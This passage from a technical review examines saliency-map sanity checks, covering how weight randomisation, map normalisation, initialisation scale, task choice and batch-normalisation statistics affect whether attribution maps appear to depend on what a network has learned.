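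This is the only evidence about magnitude in their reply, and it is thinner than the evidence about sign. It covers the few digits shown in one figure, and a sum can be small for two reasons. The attributions may all be small, or large positive and negative ones may cancel. Two more made-up models, C and D, on four pixels illustrate the difference:

| | Trained | Randomised C | Randomised D |
|---|---|---|---|
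| Raw attributions | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | −0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.0006, 0.0004, 0.0002, 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0 | 0.0012 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0012 |
| Spearman with trained map, absolute values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman with trained map, signed | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |

C differs from the trained model only in sign, and D only in magnitude. The signed correlation detects the change in C but not the one in D. On a shared scale, D's map is almost black, but if the plotting code takes absolute values, C's map is identical to the trained model's on any scale. The plain sum is close to 0 for both, so it cannot distinguish the two changes. Reporting the sum of absolute values as well would have distinguished them.

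The claims about sign and magnitude therefore need separate evidence. Sundararajan and Taly show that randomisation scrambles the signs of the attributions on MNIST, and the later ImageNet experiments support this. The attributions may plausibly shrink too in their network, but this doesn't follow from the scrambled signs.

It may not hold for other networks either, because it depends on the size of the random weights. The workshop experiments used weights with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A unit that adds up 1,000 inputs of similar size through such weights typically outputs a value about a third the size of one input, so the signal fades from layer to layer.

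Kokhlikyan and colleagues instead used Xavier initialisation, which sets the spread of the weights according to the size of each layer. If the integral were exact, the attributions would sum to the change in the output. They report that the average squared gap between the two, for ten images, rose from 2.8 in the trained Inception network to about 1.36 million in the fully randomised one. That means a typical gap of more than 1,000, so for some images the attribution sum, the output change or both must have been at least in the hundreds. Raw numbers in a randomised network can thus explode as well as vanish. Even where they vanish, it is a separate question whether a small sum means that the network has learned nothing.

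### Demonstrations of hidden magnitude

Published comparisons leave little doubt that scaling maps separately can hide differences in magnitude. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, measured these differences for Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16, using photographs that contained objects of several classes. For each photograph, they computed one map per class and compared the maps in pairs. The zeros fell on almost exactly the same pixels in both maps, but the average raw values differed by up to 80% of the larger average, so one map could be five times as strong as the other, a difference that normalisation hides.

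The comparison is between two classes in one trained network, and it doesn't show that the hidden difference is useful. Gu and Tresp's improved method divides each map by its own total before subtracting one from the other. This removes differences in overall magnitude, so the class information the method recovers must come from differences in pattern.

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) show how the plotting code alone can change the look of a saliency map. They took one LRP map from a network that detects disease and damage in barley grains and plotted it four times, dividing it by its own maximum, the maximum over a set of maps, its own 99th percentile, and the 99th percentile over the set. The attributions were the same each time, but the pictures differed. They chose the last option because it keeps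 different maps visually comparable and limits the effect of outliers.

Neither study compares trained with untrained networks. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) comes closer. It applies cascading randomisation to networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their input, and reports that the gradient maps "looked blank" once all the weights were random. Min-max scaling stretches any map that isn't perfectly uniform to fill the full range, so a blank picture suggests that the plotting preserved some magnitude information, that the gradients were practically constant, or that a few extreme pixels used up the whole range. Networks retrained on shuffled labels had gradients that were all zero, so no scaling could have produced a pattern.

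*Making Image Explanations Human-Centric*, by the AI-monitoring software company Fiddler AI, gives a more vivid illustration. It applies integrated gradients to a Swin Transformer, an image classifier from Microsoft, on one picture of an eagle and a magpie. For a random network, the maps for "eagle" and "magpie" look alike when each has its own scale, but differ visibly when they share one. Because this shared scale covers two classes in one network, Fiddler AI compares the trained and random networks separately, by adding up the attributions inside a box around each bird. The sums are negligible for the random network and clearly larger for the trained one, where each bird also counts against the other bird's class. Attributing a probability may exaggerate this contrast, because a random network that spreads its probability over many classes gives each one only a small probability, which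 leaves little change to attribute. The example illustrates the effect of scaling, but one hand-picked image with two hand-drawn boxes cannot show how common the effect is.

### What the viewer still sees

The full 2018 paper answers much of the reply, since it scores the maps both with and without signs. The correlation disappears when the signs are kept, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an analyst who sees only the picture is still misled. When they drew maps with separate colours for positive and negative attributions, as the reply recommends, the shape of the input remained clear.

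Taking absolute values cannot explain why integrated gradients also kept a fairly high SSIM on ImageNet, since those scores came from signed maps. An effect similar to that of shared zeros might explain some of it. With the usual SSIM constants for a range of −1 to 1, $C_2$ is 0.0036. Two unrelated patches with means near zero and standard deviations of 0.02 then get an SSIM of about 0.82 because both are nearly flat. When an outlier sets the scale of a map, many of its patches may be this flat.

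Even specialists can mistake the pictures for the attributions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the integrated gradients attributions in the 2018 tests as changing "only slightly", which fits the pictures but not the signed values.

Other experiments confirm that the outline persists under randomisation. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps on VGG-16 kept the structure of a bird after several blocks were randomised, and gradient times input kept the shape of a 3 for a network fitted to randomised data. Modified versions of both methods removed much of that structure. So changing the attributions themselves can produce a difference that viewers can see without having to notice a colour or read a number.

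Sundararajan and Taly concede the main point, that people use the pictures and not the numbers, and call for more careful visualisation. In the 2019 follow-up, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues tested part of this on five ophthalmologists, using retinal photographs and maps from a network that detects diabetic eye disease. For 87 images, they showed the same attributions drawn plainly and with the extremes cut off. The doctors preferred the plain version about two to one. The plain version more often missed features they considered important, while the clipped version more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The drawing alone changed what the doctors took from the attributions. But they saw no maps from an untrained network, so the study doesn't show whether a printed sum or a shared scale would have warned them about one.

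Both steps criticised in 2018 are still in use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, takes the absolute value of every map and applies min-max scaling before computing any score. Its stated reason is to assess where the relevance lies and not "arbitrary scale differences". Removing scale differences makes sense when comparing different methods, because a plain gradient and an integrated gradient have different units. It is harder to justify when comparing two networks with the same method and the same kind of output, because the units match and a difference in scale reflects a difference between the functions the networks compute.

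## The view that randomisation can detect dependence on weights but cannot rank methods

Binder and colleagues agree with both sides of the 2018 dispute that an explanation should depend on the model's weights. They object to a later use of the parameter randomisation test, in which researchers rank saliency methods by how much their maps change and treat the largest change as the best result. In the CVPR 2023 version of their paper, they argue that the similarity score should serve only as a "binary test" of whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all. If one method's similarity falls to 0.4 and another's to 0.2, that doesn't make the second method better.

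One argument for this view is that pure noise gets an almost ideal score, so the test favours noisy methods. The other is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised, so the largest possible change is the wrong target.

Researchers have only partly taken this advice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which compares several versions of an LRP-based method, cites the criticism and calls the test a complementary diagnostic. It still describes the version with the lowest similarity as performing "best", though it puts the word in quotation marks.

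### Blurring the regions that a map highlights

The argument starts from a conflict between two tests. The randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random values and leaves the image unchanged. An occlusion test uses the trained network and covers the regions of the image that a map marks as most important. If the map is right, the class score should drop quickly.

Binder and colleagues ran both tests on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images with three trained classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the occlusion test, they found the 30 regions of each image with the highest average attribution, replaced them one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the softmax score fell. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image stays closer to a real photograph than one with random patches. For the randomisation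 test, they randomised the layers from the top down and computed SSIM after dividing each map by its root second moment, so differences in raw magnitude did not affect the result.

The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP. LRP divides the output score among the inputs of each neuron, layer by layer. If $R_j$ is the share, or relevance, of neuron $j$, $a_i$ the activation of its input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them, then, leaving out biases,

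$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The versions differ in how they treat negative contributions. Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and two inputs that contributed 3 and −1. The basic rule passes down 3 and −1, while the positive-only rule passes down 2 and 0. Another common rule doubles the positive share and subtracts the negative share, which gives 4 and −2. All three pairs sum to 2, so the neuron passes on the same total relevance it received.

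Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly in the randomisation test because their maps changed little when the weights were randomised. Yet Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the three gradient-based methods in a test that blurred the highlighted regions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which analyses LRP and gradients in a common mathematical framework, reports a similar disagreement between tests. On VGG-16, one version of LRP kept an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.341 with the original map after full randomisation, but did best in a test that alters the highest-rated pixels first.

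Most of the researchers behind the 2022 comparison had also helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. The occlusion test also has faults, and they name two. A partly blurred photograph is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the scores change with the way the image is damaged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a variant that starts from a blurred image and restores the most highly rated features first, but this also depends on the choice of blur.

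Blurring may also favour some methods. It removes most of the detail from a patch of fur but barely changes a patch of clear sky. A method that only traces edges and texture will therefore highlight regions where blurring removes a lot of detail, whatever the network has learned. An ordinary edge detector would have been a useful control.

Occlusion and randomisation can also rank methods differently because they measure different things. Occlusion measures whether the highlighted regions matter to one trained network, while randomisation measures whether the map would change for a different network. On photographs with one sharp object in front of a plain background, an edge detector could do well in the occlusion test but would fail the randomisation test completely. The difference in rankings is therefore a reason to look more closely at both tests, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

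### What survives when the top layers are random

Midway through a top-down cascade, the network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper layers. Binder and colleagues give three reasons why a faithful map of this network should resemble the original map.

The lower layers, $\phi$, already ignore some pixels. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map will leave that pixel dark both before and after those layers are randomised. One experiment kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. A face, a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out in the LRP maps for three photographs both before and after randomisation, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed faint. The same smooth areas were already faint in a map that explained only the activations at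 layer 12, without any of the layers above.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar pattern for its own attribution method. As the randomisation moved down through VGG-16, the structure of a sea lion disappeared from the map before the low-level edges did. The paper's explanation is that the features for those edges stay intact until late in the sequence. Both demonstrations use a handful of pictures, but their logic doesn't depend on the number of pictures.

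Skip connections are the next reason. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input, which travels around the block on a skip connection. If an experimenter randomises weights inside one block, the copy still gets through. Near a given image, the network then behaves roughly like a sum,

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights $\theta$. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP map barely changed. They could also split the map by path. The part that came through the skip connection stayed almost the same, while the weaker part that came through the random weights changed a lot.

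An unchanged map was correct here because the network's output had largely stayed the same. But this test randomised only one layer. The usual cascade starts with the final layer, which has no skip connection around it, and randomising that layer immediately drops the network's accuracy to chance. Skip connections can still carry spatial patterns up from the lower layers then, but they no longer preserve the logits.

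The third reason applies to any ReLU network. A neuron in the lowest random layer adds up the activations from below, each multiplied by a random weight, and strong activations tend to dominate this sum. Suppose the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Divide the activations into a strong group of $n_L$ and a weak group of $n_S$, with every strong activation at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. Write $L$ and $S$ for the weighted sums of the two groups. Both sums are normally distributed around 0, and their standard deviations are

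$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{\text{strong}} x^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{\sum_{\text{weak}} x^2}$$

The ratio $S/L$ then follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. When the strong group's sum is positive, the probability that the weak group matches or overtakes it is at most

$$P(S \ge L \mid L > 0) \le \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right)$$

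For example, with five activations of 10 and five of 1, $K = 10$, the groups are equal in size, and the probability is $\arctan(0.1)/\pi$, or about 3.2%. If the two sums are compared by absolute value, the weak group's sum is larger about 6.3% of the time.

The formula does not depend on the spread $\sigma$, so smaller random weights would shrink the sums but leave the strong group dominant just as often. As in the earlier one-filter example, a map could lose nearly all its raw magnitude and keep its bright regions in place.

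The number of activations matters as well as their size. If the weak activations were a hundred times as numerous, the probability would rise to 25%, the same as for two equally strong groups. To see whether this happens in practice, Binder and colleagues measured the activations in their three trained networks on 1,000 images and compared the strongest 5%, 10% and 15% in each layer with various shares of the weakest. The estimated probabilities were mostly low, partly because at least 30% of the activations in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are exactly zero and contribute nothing.

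The theorem concerns the network's activations. It extends to saliency maps only if the method gives more relevance to inputs that contributed more to a neuron. Binder and colleagues prove that gradient times input and some versions of LRP do this, as do Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. The plain gradient doesn't, because the gradient at an activation includes the activation's weight but not its size. Gradient maps can therefore change more under randomisation, and this reflects what the method measures more than how faithful it is.

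The proof covers a single neuron, and the claim about whole networks rests on examples like the fish and the flagstick. The argument also gets weaker as the cascade goes on, because once every layer is random, no trained features remain for a map to reflect. The theorem still applies, but the activations at the bottom are now the pixels, so whatever dominates comes from the photograph. A map's survival can therefore be a sign of learned features only while some layers are still trained, and in the 2018 experiments Guided Backpropagation survived even after every layer was randomised.

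### Randomising from the bottom up

If trained lower layers keep a map from changing, an experimenter can randomise those layers first. Binder and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared randomising the lower layers first with randomising the upper layers first, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs. Two of these researchers had also worked on Binder and colleagues' paper.

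In both orders, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was randomised. But every method's maps changed more in the bottom-up order, and the differences between methods shrank. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP, which had hardly changed under top-down randomisation, now changed much more. The reason was visible in intermediate LRP explanations. Randomising the network's first layer disrupted the explanations of a middle layer and of the output, while randomising the last layer disrupted only those of the output, and less severely.

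However, the order had surprisingly little effect on how the methods ranked. Hedström and colleagues suspect that SSIM's sensitivity to noise still influenced the ranking. When they switched to a revised test, which compares how complex the maps are before and after full randomisation, the ranking changed a great deal and Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient. A ranking that depends this much on how the experimenter scores the maps is weak evidence about the methods, which supports the case against ranking them.

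Both cascades end with a fully random network, so apart from chance, the order of randomisation can only affect the steps in between. The simplest way to find out whether a trained model's map differs from an untrained model's is to skip those steps and compare the two maps directly, as the revised test does.

Some methods respond to randomisation whatever order the layers are randomised in. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs. The paper runs the test top-down, bottom-up and one layer at a time, shuffling the weights within each layer. In the top-down and bottom-up versions, the map lost its structure after the first step, and the correlations were low in all three versions. Running all three takes little extra work and rules out the possibility that the result came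 from one unlucky order.

### Results that depend on the task

A map can also change little when the weights are randomised because of the task the network was trained on. An MNIST image contains a single digit on a black background. A network trained to classify the digit should rely on the digit, and a random network will also respond mostly to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps may therefore be similar even if the saliency method works perfectly.

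Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put this in causal terms. They draw a graph with four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the choice of model $M$ (trained or random) and the resulting map $S$. The map depends on the image and the model. The task influences both, since it determines which images there are and what the trained model learns. They therefore treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. Their remedy is to average that effect over several tasks:

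$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random model. If the sum contains only the usual task, this is the same as the 2018 comparison.

The task changes the size of the effect in the randomisation test, because "the trained model" is a different network for each task. "Confounder" is not quite the right word for this, because the test compares two models on the same image, and holding the image fixed already prevents the task from distorting the comparison. The practical advice is still to try tasks where a trained and a random network should use different features of the image.

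Yona and Greenfeld built three kinds:

- They deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% test accuracy.
- They placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, with labels that depended only on the picture from one group of five classes. A ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77%.

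In the second and third kinds of task, the correct map is known in advance, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation found it. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map concentrated on the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures. Guided Backpropagation passes a test on these tasks that it failed in 2018.

The half-digit task shows that the averaged test is easy to pass. If the ordinary digit task and the deletion task are equally likely, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3, because half of the images in the deletion task have lost their lower half. Suppose Guided Backpropagation shows no difference on the ordinary task and a nonzero difference $D$ on the deletion task. Then $\Lambda = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{3}D$, which isn't zero, so the method passes. In general, one task with a visible difference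 is enough unless another task cancels it. Yona and Greenfeld concede that the condition may be too weak to separate existing methods. They also judge the maps by eye from a few examples, which the 2018 experiments had shown to be risky.

Even so, the criticism is valid. Similar maps on MNIST are poor evidence against a method, because correct maps would also look similar. And if a method passes on an artificial task, an analyst still needs to know whether it distinguishes networks on the kind of images they work with.

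Kokhlikyan and colleagues show that the kind of data also matters. In their experiments, integrated gradients kept the outline of a photograph after randomisation, but its attributions for sentences in BERT lost their pattern. Retraining BERT on random labels also visibly changed those attributions. They conclude that findings about images don't apply directly to text.

The contrast arises partly because the photographs were scored mainly with SSIM and the sentences mainly with cosine similarity. The signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero for both, though it varied more for text, so integrated gradients responded to the weights in both networks. The difference was that the maps for photographs kept a recognisable shape, which the maps for sentences could not do because a sentence has no outline.

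The two networks also differ in that the randomised image classifier developed a large gap between the attribution sum and the change in the output, while BERT did not. Because only one architecture was tested for each kind of data, it is hard to tell how much of the contrast is due to text rather than architecture. It is therefore safer to treat a pass or fail as applying only to a method on a particular network and dataset.

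### A map that never changes

These arguments do not justify using a method whose map stays the same whatever happens to the weights. Binder and colleagues state that their results do not contradict the basic claim of the 2018 paper, and Yona and Greenfeld also accept that nobody should use a model-independent method for debugging. Trained lower layers, skip connections and simple tasks can all explain why a map changes only a little, but not why it doesn't change at all when every layer is random and the two networks should differ on the task.

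Good results in the occlusion test don't make such a method trustworthy either. If a map approximates the photograph, and blurring the photograph where the map is brightest confuses the classifier, then the test shows that classifiers rely on the detailed parts of photographs, which may be true and even useful. But an engineer trying to diagnose a broken network would get the same map as before it broke.

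A subtler defence is that the method's calculation depends on the weights even if the map doesn't. *Playing the Network Backward* tests this by treating a backward pass as a distribution over paths from the output down to the pixels, and measuring the distance between the path distributions of a trained and a randomised network on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance jumped after the first layer was randomised and soon levelled off near the value for two fully random networks, even for methods whose maps kept much of their structure. The paths contained information about the weights, but it was lost when they were added up at each pixel. The paper still concludes that the "map-level failure stands", which is right because users only see the map.

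Even the binary test is incomplete until someone decides how much change is enough to pass. Hedström and colleagues found that all ten methods they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, and they counted every one as a pass. By that standard, the test excludes little besides an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues had failed Guided Backpropagation because its maps stayed much the same, both by eye and on their similarity scores. The two verdicts are compatible because a small change meets the first standard but not the second, which requires a substantial one.

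## Whether a larger raw magnitude shows that a model has learned more

If a trained network's attributions are a thousand times larger than an untrained network's, that seems to show that the trained network's map reflects learning. For integrated gradients, the argument rests on completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in output between the baseline and the image. If they sum to almost zero, the output hardly changed, and there is almost nothing for the map to explain. In the four-pixel example, each untrained model's attributions summed to 0.0014 logits, which changes the probability in a two-class model by at most 0.00035. Normalisation then displays this negligible change at full brightness.

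Large attributions can also cancel to a sum near zero, as in model C earlier. Suppose a network has learned to compare the brightness of two patches, with the output $F = 5x_1 - 5x_2$. If both patches have brightness 1 and the baseline is black, the attributions are 5 and −5. They sum to zero because the patches match, although the network relies heavily on both. The sum of absolute values is a safer guide:

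$$|F(x) - F(x')| \le \sum_i |\text{IG}_i(x)|$$

If the right-hand side is tiny, the output change must be tiny too. Here it is 10, which does not suggest that the network is inactive.

Untrained networks often have tiny outputs. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) examined untrained ReLU networks with 150,528 inputs (enough for a 224-by-224 colour photograph) and 1,000 outputs. With a standard initialisation, the outputs were close to zero, and adding layers brought them closer. The same was true of geometric complexity, their term for the average squared size of the logits' gradient over a dataset. When they trained a large network to fit ten points on a curve, its function started almost flat and grew more complex during training, so in such a case training does create the magnitude.

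A tiny magnitude is therefore a good reason to suspect that a saliency map has little to explain. But we can infer learning from a large magnitude only if we assume that magnitude depends almost entirely on learning.

### Shrinking a network without changing its decisions

Take a ten-layer ReLU network without biases (the constants that many layers add to their weighted sums). Near a given image $x$, as Dherin and colleagues note, such a network is a product of matrices:

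$$f(x) = W_{10} P_9 W_9 \cdots P_1 W_1 x$$

The $W$ matrices hold the weights. Each $P$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit active on this image and a 0 for each inactive unit. The gradient is everything in front of $x$.

Now halve every weight matrix. The inputs to the first layer's units halve, those to the second layer's units fall to a quarter, and so on, but none of them changes sign. The same units stay active, so the $P$ matrices don't change, and the gradient picks up ten factors of one half:

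$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{halved}}}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the largest logit is still the largest, and the network's predictions and accuracy don't change. The normalised map doesn't change either, because the constant cancels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also shrink by a factor of 1,024, because the gradient shrinks by that factor at every point between the baseline and the image. On the same scale as the original network's map, the map of this fully trained network would be almost black.

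Most real networks have biases, but the result still holds if we also divide the biases of layer $l$ by $2^l$. A simpler version works for any classifier with a linear last layer. Dividing that layer's weights and biases by 1,024 leaves the network's learned features unchanged and divides every logit gradient by 1,024.

The shrinking does change the network's confidence. If the logits for two classes were 20 and 10, the network gave the first class a probability of 0.99995. After the shrinking, the logits are about 0.0195 and 0.0098, and the probability is 0.502. Raw magnitude therefore reflects how strongly the network separates the classes, which a normalised map does not show. But the shrunken network still ranks the classes in the same order, so its predictions are as accurate as before.

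Training can also increase the scale when the network has nothing left to learn about the classes. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With two classes, a logit of 3 in favour of the correct class gives a loss of 0.049, and a logit of 6 gives 0.0025. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by multiplying its logits. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, suggest this as one reason gradients kept growing during training in their experiments. It can't be the only reason, because they saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, which does not keep falling as the logits grow.

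### Confident models with faint maps

If a saliency map explains the probability instead of the logit, its raw magnitude can shrink as the model becomes more confident. For two classes, the probability gradient equals the logit gradient times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. This factor is 0.25 for an undecided model ($p = 0.5$) and about 0.001 for a confident one ($p = 0.999$). If both models have the same logit gradient, the confident model's probability gradient is about 250 times smaller.

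The two effects can work against each other. Suppose a network has a logit of 1 on some image and a logit gradient of size 1, and someone multiplies its logit by different constants:

| Logit multiplied by | Probability | Size of the logit gradient | Size of the probability gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50025 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.197 |
| 1.54 | 0.824 | 1.54 | 0.224 |
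| 7 | 0.9991 | 7 | 0.0064 |
| 14 | 0.9999992 | 14 | 0.000012 |

All five versions make the same decisions and have the same normalised map. The logit gradient grows steadily, but the probability gradient peaks when the probability is about 0.82 and then falls. The probability gradient is about 20 times smaller in the last row than in the first, although the logit gradient is 14,000 times larger. Which version seems to have "learned more" therefore depends on whether the map explains the logit or the probability.

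A gradient can also be small because earlier layers have stopped responding, much as in the one-variable example whose output levels off. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an Inception network processing 30 ImageNet images at different brightness levels. The activations changed less and less as an image approached full brightness. In the deepest Inception layer, the pattern of activations barely changed above about 60% brightness.

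Integrated gradients avoid this problem. If a model's probability rises from 0.5 for a black image to 0.999 for the photograph, the attributions sum to the increase, 0.499, however flat the function is at the photograph.

### How the choice of random weights sets the gap

An experimenter who compares a trained network with an untrained one has to choose how large the random weights should be. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out what this choice does to the gradient. On its way back through a ReLU layer, the gradient's variance changes by the factor

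$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{n}\,\text{Var}(w)$$

where $\hat{n}$ is the number of connections that carry gradient back to each input of the layer and $\text{Var}(w)$ is the variance of the weights. The ½ is there because, on average, ReLU blocks half of the gradient. The factor equals 1 if the weights have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/\hat{n}}$, and the gradient then keeps its size from layer to layer. This choice is now known as He initialisation. With any other choice the error compounds. If each layer multiplies the gradient by $\beta$, then $L$ layers multiply it by $\beta^L$.

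Kaiming He and colleagues compare two untrained versions of a VGG image classifier with ten convolutional layers. In one, their rule sets the standard deviation of the initial weights to between 0.021 and 0.059, depending on the layer. In the other, the standard deviation is 0.01 in every layer, and the gradient that travels from the tenth convolutional layer back to the second is about 17,000 times smaller.

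The two sides in the dispute over randomisation tests used different controls. Adebayo and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01 for the MNIST convolutional network in their full paper, the same value that Sundararajan and Taly report for the workshop experiments. Binder and colleagues used He initialisation. Other work also uses 0.01; for example, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applies it to a ResNet-50.

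The MNIST network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, so it is small enough to work out the difference by hand. He and colleagues consider it equally valid to count the connections coming into each unit, which is the version used here. The calculation leaves out biases and assumes that the convolutions preserve the image size:

| Layer | Incoming connections per unit | Standard deviation under He initialisation | Ratio to 0.01 |
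|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 25 | 0.283 | 28.3 |
| Second convolution | 800 | 0.050 | 5.0 |
| Fully connected | 3,136 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Output | 1,024 | 0.044 | 4.4 |

The four ratios multiply to about 1,600. Raising the standard deviation of a normal distribution is the same as multiplying every random draw by a constant, so the argument about halved weights applies here too. The same random numbers give the same normalised map in both cases, although the raw magnitudes differ by a factor of about 1,600. An experimenter could therefore create or remove a thousandfold gap between the trained and untrained networks by changing only the scale of the untrained network's initial weights.

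This matters when someone treats the raw gap as evidence that a model has learned more, but it did not affect the scores that Binder and colleagues computed after dividing each map by its root second moment.

Raw magnitudes can differ widely even between sensible initialisation schemes, so using one does not settle whether a larger magnitude shows more learning. Xavier initialisation, an older rule that ignores the effect of ReLU, gives standard deviations smaller than He initialisation's by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per layer. Over 22 layers, these factors multiply to about 2,000, but He and colleagues found that a 22-layer network could learn from either starting point. At 30 layers, the network with Xavier weights stopped learning because its gradients had become too small.

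Raw magnitudes also vary by chance from one random network to another. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) cites a result on how fast a random ReLU network's output changes as the input moves in one fixed direction. This rate approximately follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm approximately follows a bell curve. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, about one random network in six has a rate more than 2.7 times the median, and another one in six has a rate below the median divided by 2.7, so a ratio based on one random network is unreliable.

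### Batch normalisation in a network that has seen no data

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the signal at a steady size during training. For each channel, such a layer subtracts a mean $m$, divides by a standard deviation and applies two learned numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$\text{BN}(u) = \gamma\,\frac{u - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $v$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $m$ and $v$ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses those averages when the network makes predictions or saliency maps.

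In a network that has never processed an image, the batch-normalisation layers keep their starting values, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so they pass the signal on almost unchanged. Leutenegger (2026) points out this difference between untrained and trained networks in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*. The difference affects raw magnitude because each of these layers multiplies the gradient by $\gamma/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$, where $v$ is the stored variance. A trained network therefore differs from an untrained control both in its weights and in whether its normalisation layers noticeably change the signal.

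Suppose, for illustration, that the random weights in each of ten layers halve the size of both the signal and the gradient, and that $\gamma$ is 1. The gradient's final size then depends on the stored statistics:

| Statistics in the untrained network | Combined effect of one layer | Effect of ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (standard deviation 1) | ½ | 1/1,024 |
| Computed from images passing through this network | 1 | 1 |
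| Left over from the trained network (standard deviation 2) | ¼ | about 1/1,000,000 |

All three rows use the same random weights. The last row can arise when an experimenter overwrites the weights but forgets the stored averages. Adebayo and colleagues avoided that in Inception v3 by randomising the batch-normalisation variables along with the weights, though this produces yet another kind of control. Mismatched statistics may explain why the raw numbers of a randomised Inception network exploded in the experiments by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, even though Xavier weights would make the signal fade in a plain ReLU network.

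A better-matched control is easy to make. Leutenegger passed images through the untrained network 50 times in training mode without updating any weights, so that the normalisation layers collected statistics, and checked that the convolutional weights had not changed. For saliency maps, this calibration would also stop the choice of initialisation from affecting magnitude, except in layers without batch normalisation after them, typically the last one. If the random weights are a hundred times smaller, the stored standard deviation is too, and the two changes cancel.

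Leutenegger was studying how closely networks resemble the brain, and a later paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026), shows that a scaling convention can also decide that comparison. The paper compared networks with brain scans of the primary visual cortex by checking whether the same pairs of images produced similar responses in both. In one dataset, the untrained network led by 0.030 on a correlation scale, but removing a response profile common to all the images cut the lead to 0.005. In a second dataset, it led by 0.116 only when that profile was left in, and removing differences in response amplitude changed this to −0.009. These results are a parallel, not evidence about saliency maps, and amplitude favoured the untrained network in this case.

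### LAYER's magnitude check

*LAYER*, the study of low back pain from November 2025, relies on raw magnitude for its randomisation test. Its network examines three-dimensional ultrasound scans and predicts whether a patient has a form of muscle pain. To find out which tissue matters, the researchers mask one of six tissue layers at a time, such as the muscle or the deep fat, and record how far the logit $z$ moves:

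$$\text{saliency of layer } i = \big|\,z(\text{scan}) - z(\text{scan with layer } i \text{ masked})\,\big|$$

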